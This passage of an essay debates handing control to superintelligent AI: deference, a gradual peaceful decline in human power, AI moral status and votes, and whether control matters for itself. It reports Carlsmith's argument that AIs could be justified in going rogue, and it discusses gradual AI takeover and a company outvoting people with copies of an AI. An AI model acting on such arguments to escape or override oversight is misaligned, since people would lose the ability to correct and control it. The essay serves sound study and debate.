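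Another kind of test would hide from an AI something that people have already learned. One proposal for safety research is to remove a year's results from an AI's training data and see whether it can rediscover them. A moral version might train an AI only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it condemns slavery. Passing would be impressive, but people could judge the answer only because they already accept that slavery is wrong. The test could not confirm that an AI was right about something people still get wrong, which is where Bentham's Bulldog expects the greatest benefit.

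Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses a narrower idea of deference, in which AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and choosing strategy. These AIs must not be scheming and must be wise even where feedback is poor or absent. It recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, presumably because people have a better chance of checking them. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, wants AIs to be immensely superior before they take over most decisions. The two recommendations concern different stages, but together they show that as AIs get smarter, people have more reason to hand over control but are less able to tell whether they should.

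The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, doubts that every question has a right answer. For example, one person has a right to play music and her neighbour has a right to quiet, and no fact settles where to draw the line. He thinks machines might apply the rules once people had worked them out, and send the hard cases back to them. If he is right, superhuman intelligence gives an AI no special authority over such questions, though the AI could still help the neighbours find an arrangement neither had thought of.

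### A peaceful decline in human power

Others have responded to Kulveit and colleagues by arguing that people could lose power to AIs gradually and peacefully, and that this could be a good thing. Duvenaud treats the aristocracy's loss of power as a warning, but they find hope in it because most other people became better off. They also argue that the world isn't zero-sum. People who owned land, shares or businesses could live by trading with AIs, much as retired people live on their savings today, while the law protected them from much stronger neighbours.

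The comparison with aristocrats is weakest in assuming that the law would keep protecting human property. Aristocrats kept many of their estates, but they lived among other humans, who needed the same kinds of food and houses and often wanted to marry into their families. Critics ask why superintelligences would enforce human property rights at all, since chimpanzees could not have devised a legal system that kept people out of the forest. Even if the law held, AIs that invested better than people could legally end up owning nearly everything. A peaceful decline may be pleasant for a generation or two, but what happens later depends on the AIs' values.

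The second part of the argument doesn't depend on whether humans do well. Carlsmith thinks AIs might well be moral patients, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. He asks readers to look past the technical language of alignment and see a vast number of workers without pay, rights or alternatives, whom people confine, alter and delete when convenient. He thinks that in some such cases AIs would be justified in going rogue, even by the standards of human morality.

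If AIs do have claims of this kind, people would owe them part of a handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds economic and political rights, and expects them to become so numerous that they would then make nearly all decisions. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he tells readers not to take the number too literally. If digital minds did greatly outnumber humans, keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more minds than a handover would.

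Giving AIs votes creates a problem that protecting them from cruelty does not. Suppose the country of ten million gives each conscious AI one vote, and a company starts a billion copies of an AI that admires the company. The copies would have 99% of the votes. They might be conscious, and it might be wrong to delete them, but the company would have decided the election by creating them. AIs' moral status is therefore a strong reason not to own or mistreat them, but a much weaker reason to let them outvote everyone else before somebody has solved the problem of copies.

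### For itself or for its results?

The best case for valuing control only for its results starts from how readily people give it up. We elect representatives, obey air traffic controllers and let surgeons cut us open. Suppose 10,000 children a year would die under a health service run by people, and 100 under one run by AI. A minister who kept the human service to preserve human control would struggle to justify the 9,900 additional deaths to the children's parents. Few people think that cancer researchers need the votes of people who know nothing about cancer, and Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only for its results.

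Human control also has a poor record. People were in charge during every war and every government-caused famine. If human control were valuable in itself, a future in which people used it to enslave one another would be better in one way than a future under a gentle AI government, and few of us would want to claim that.

Those who value control for itself can reply that these examples compare good results with bad ones. A fair test of their view needs cases with equal results. For example, two countries might have the same excellent constitution. People in the first argued over it for thirty years, changed their minds and settled their quarrels, while the second received it from an AI one morning. Many people would think the first country had something the second lacked, even if their laws and incomes were identical.

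In setting out the case against his own view, Davidson raises the possibility that some people's idea of a good future includes actual humans working out together what a good future is. An AI could simulate that discussion and carry out its conclusion, but most of the value would be missing if what mattered was that people took part. Carlsmith, too, usually imagines people still trying to understand and shape their situation, with superintelligent AIs as honest and friendly assistants. He thinks people might eventually embrace a wholesale handover, but wants them to be as wise and well informed as possible first.

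Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, suggest how to keep some of this without ignoring better advice. *Phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. They propose that people exercise their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligence's advice whenever they can. A town planning a school could work out its own proposal first and then ask the AI what it had overlooked. The residents would benefit from most of the AI's knowledge and still do some of the thinking themselves. This takes time, so it suits planning a school better than responding to an epidemic.

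Both sides are partly right. Having a say in one's own life and community seems to be worth something apart from its results, but not enough to justify thousands of deaths. People have a much weaker claim to a say over distant galaxies, or over other minds that have lives of their own to run. Bentham's Bulldog allows for this by suggesting that people might keep the solar system and let AIs decide about the rest. Someone who values self-government would still want to know whether the AIs could later take the solar system too.

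One way to separate the two kinds of value is to ask what people would still want to decide if they knew an AI would decide better. Most parents would probably let it choose their child's medicine, but not the child's name. Similarly, a country with an AI whose goodness was beyond doubt might let it run monetary policy, but keep control over schools and public holidays, along with the right to change its mind. As long as nobody can check the AI's ethics, people have a reason to keep control over much more than that, even if they care only about results.
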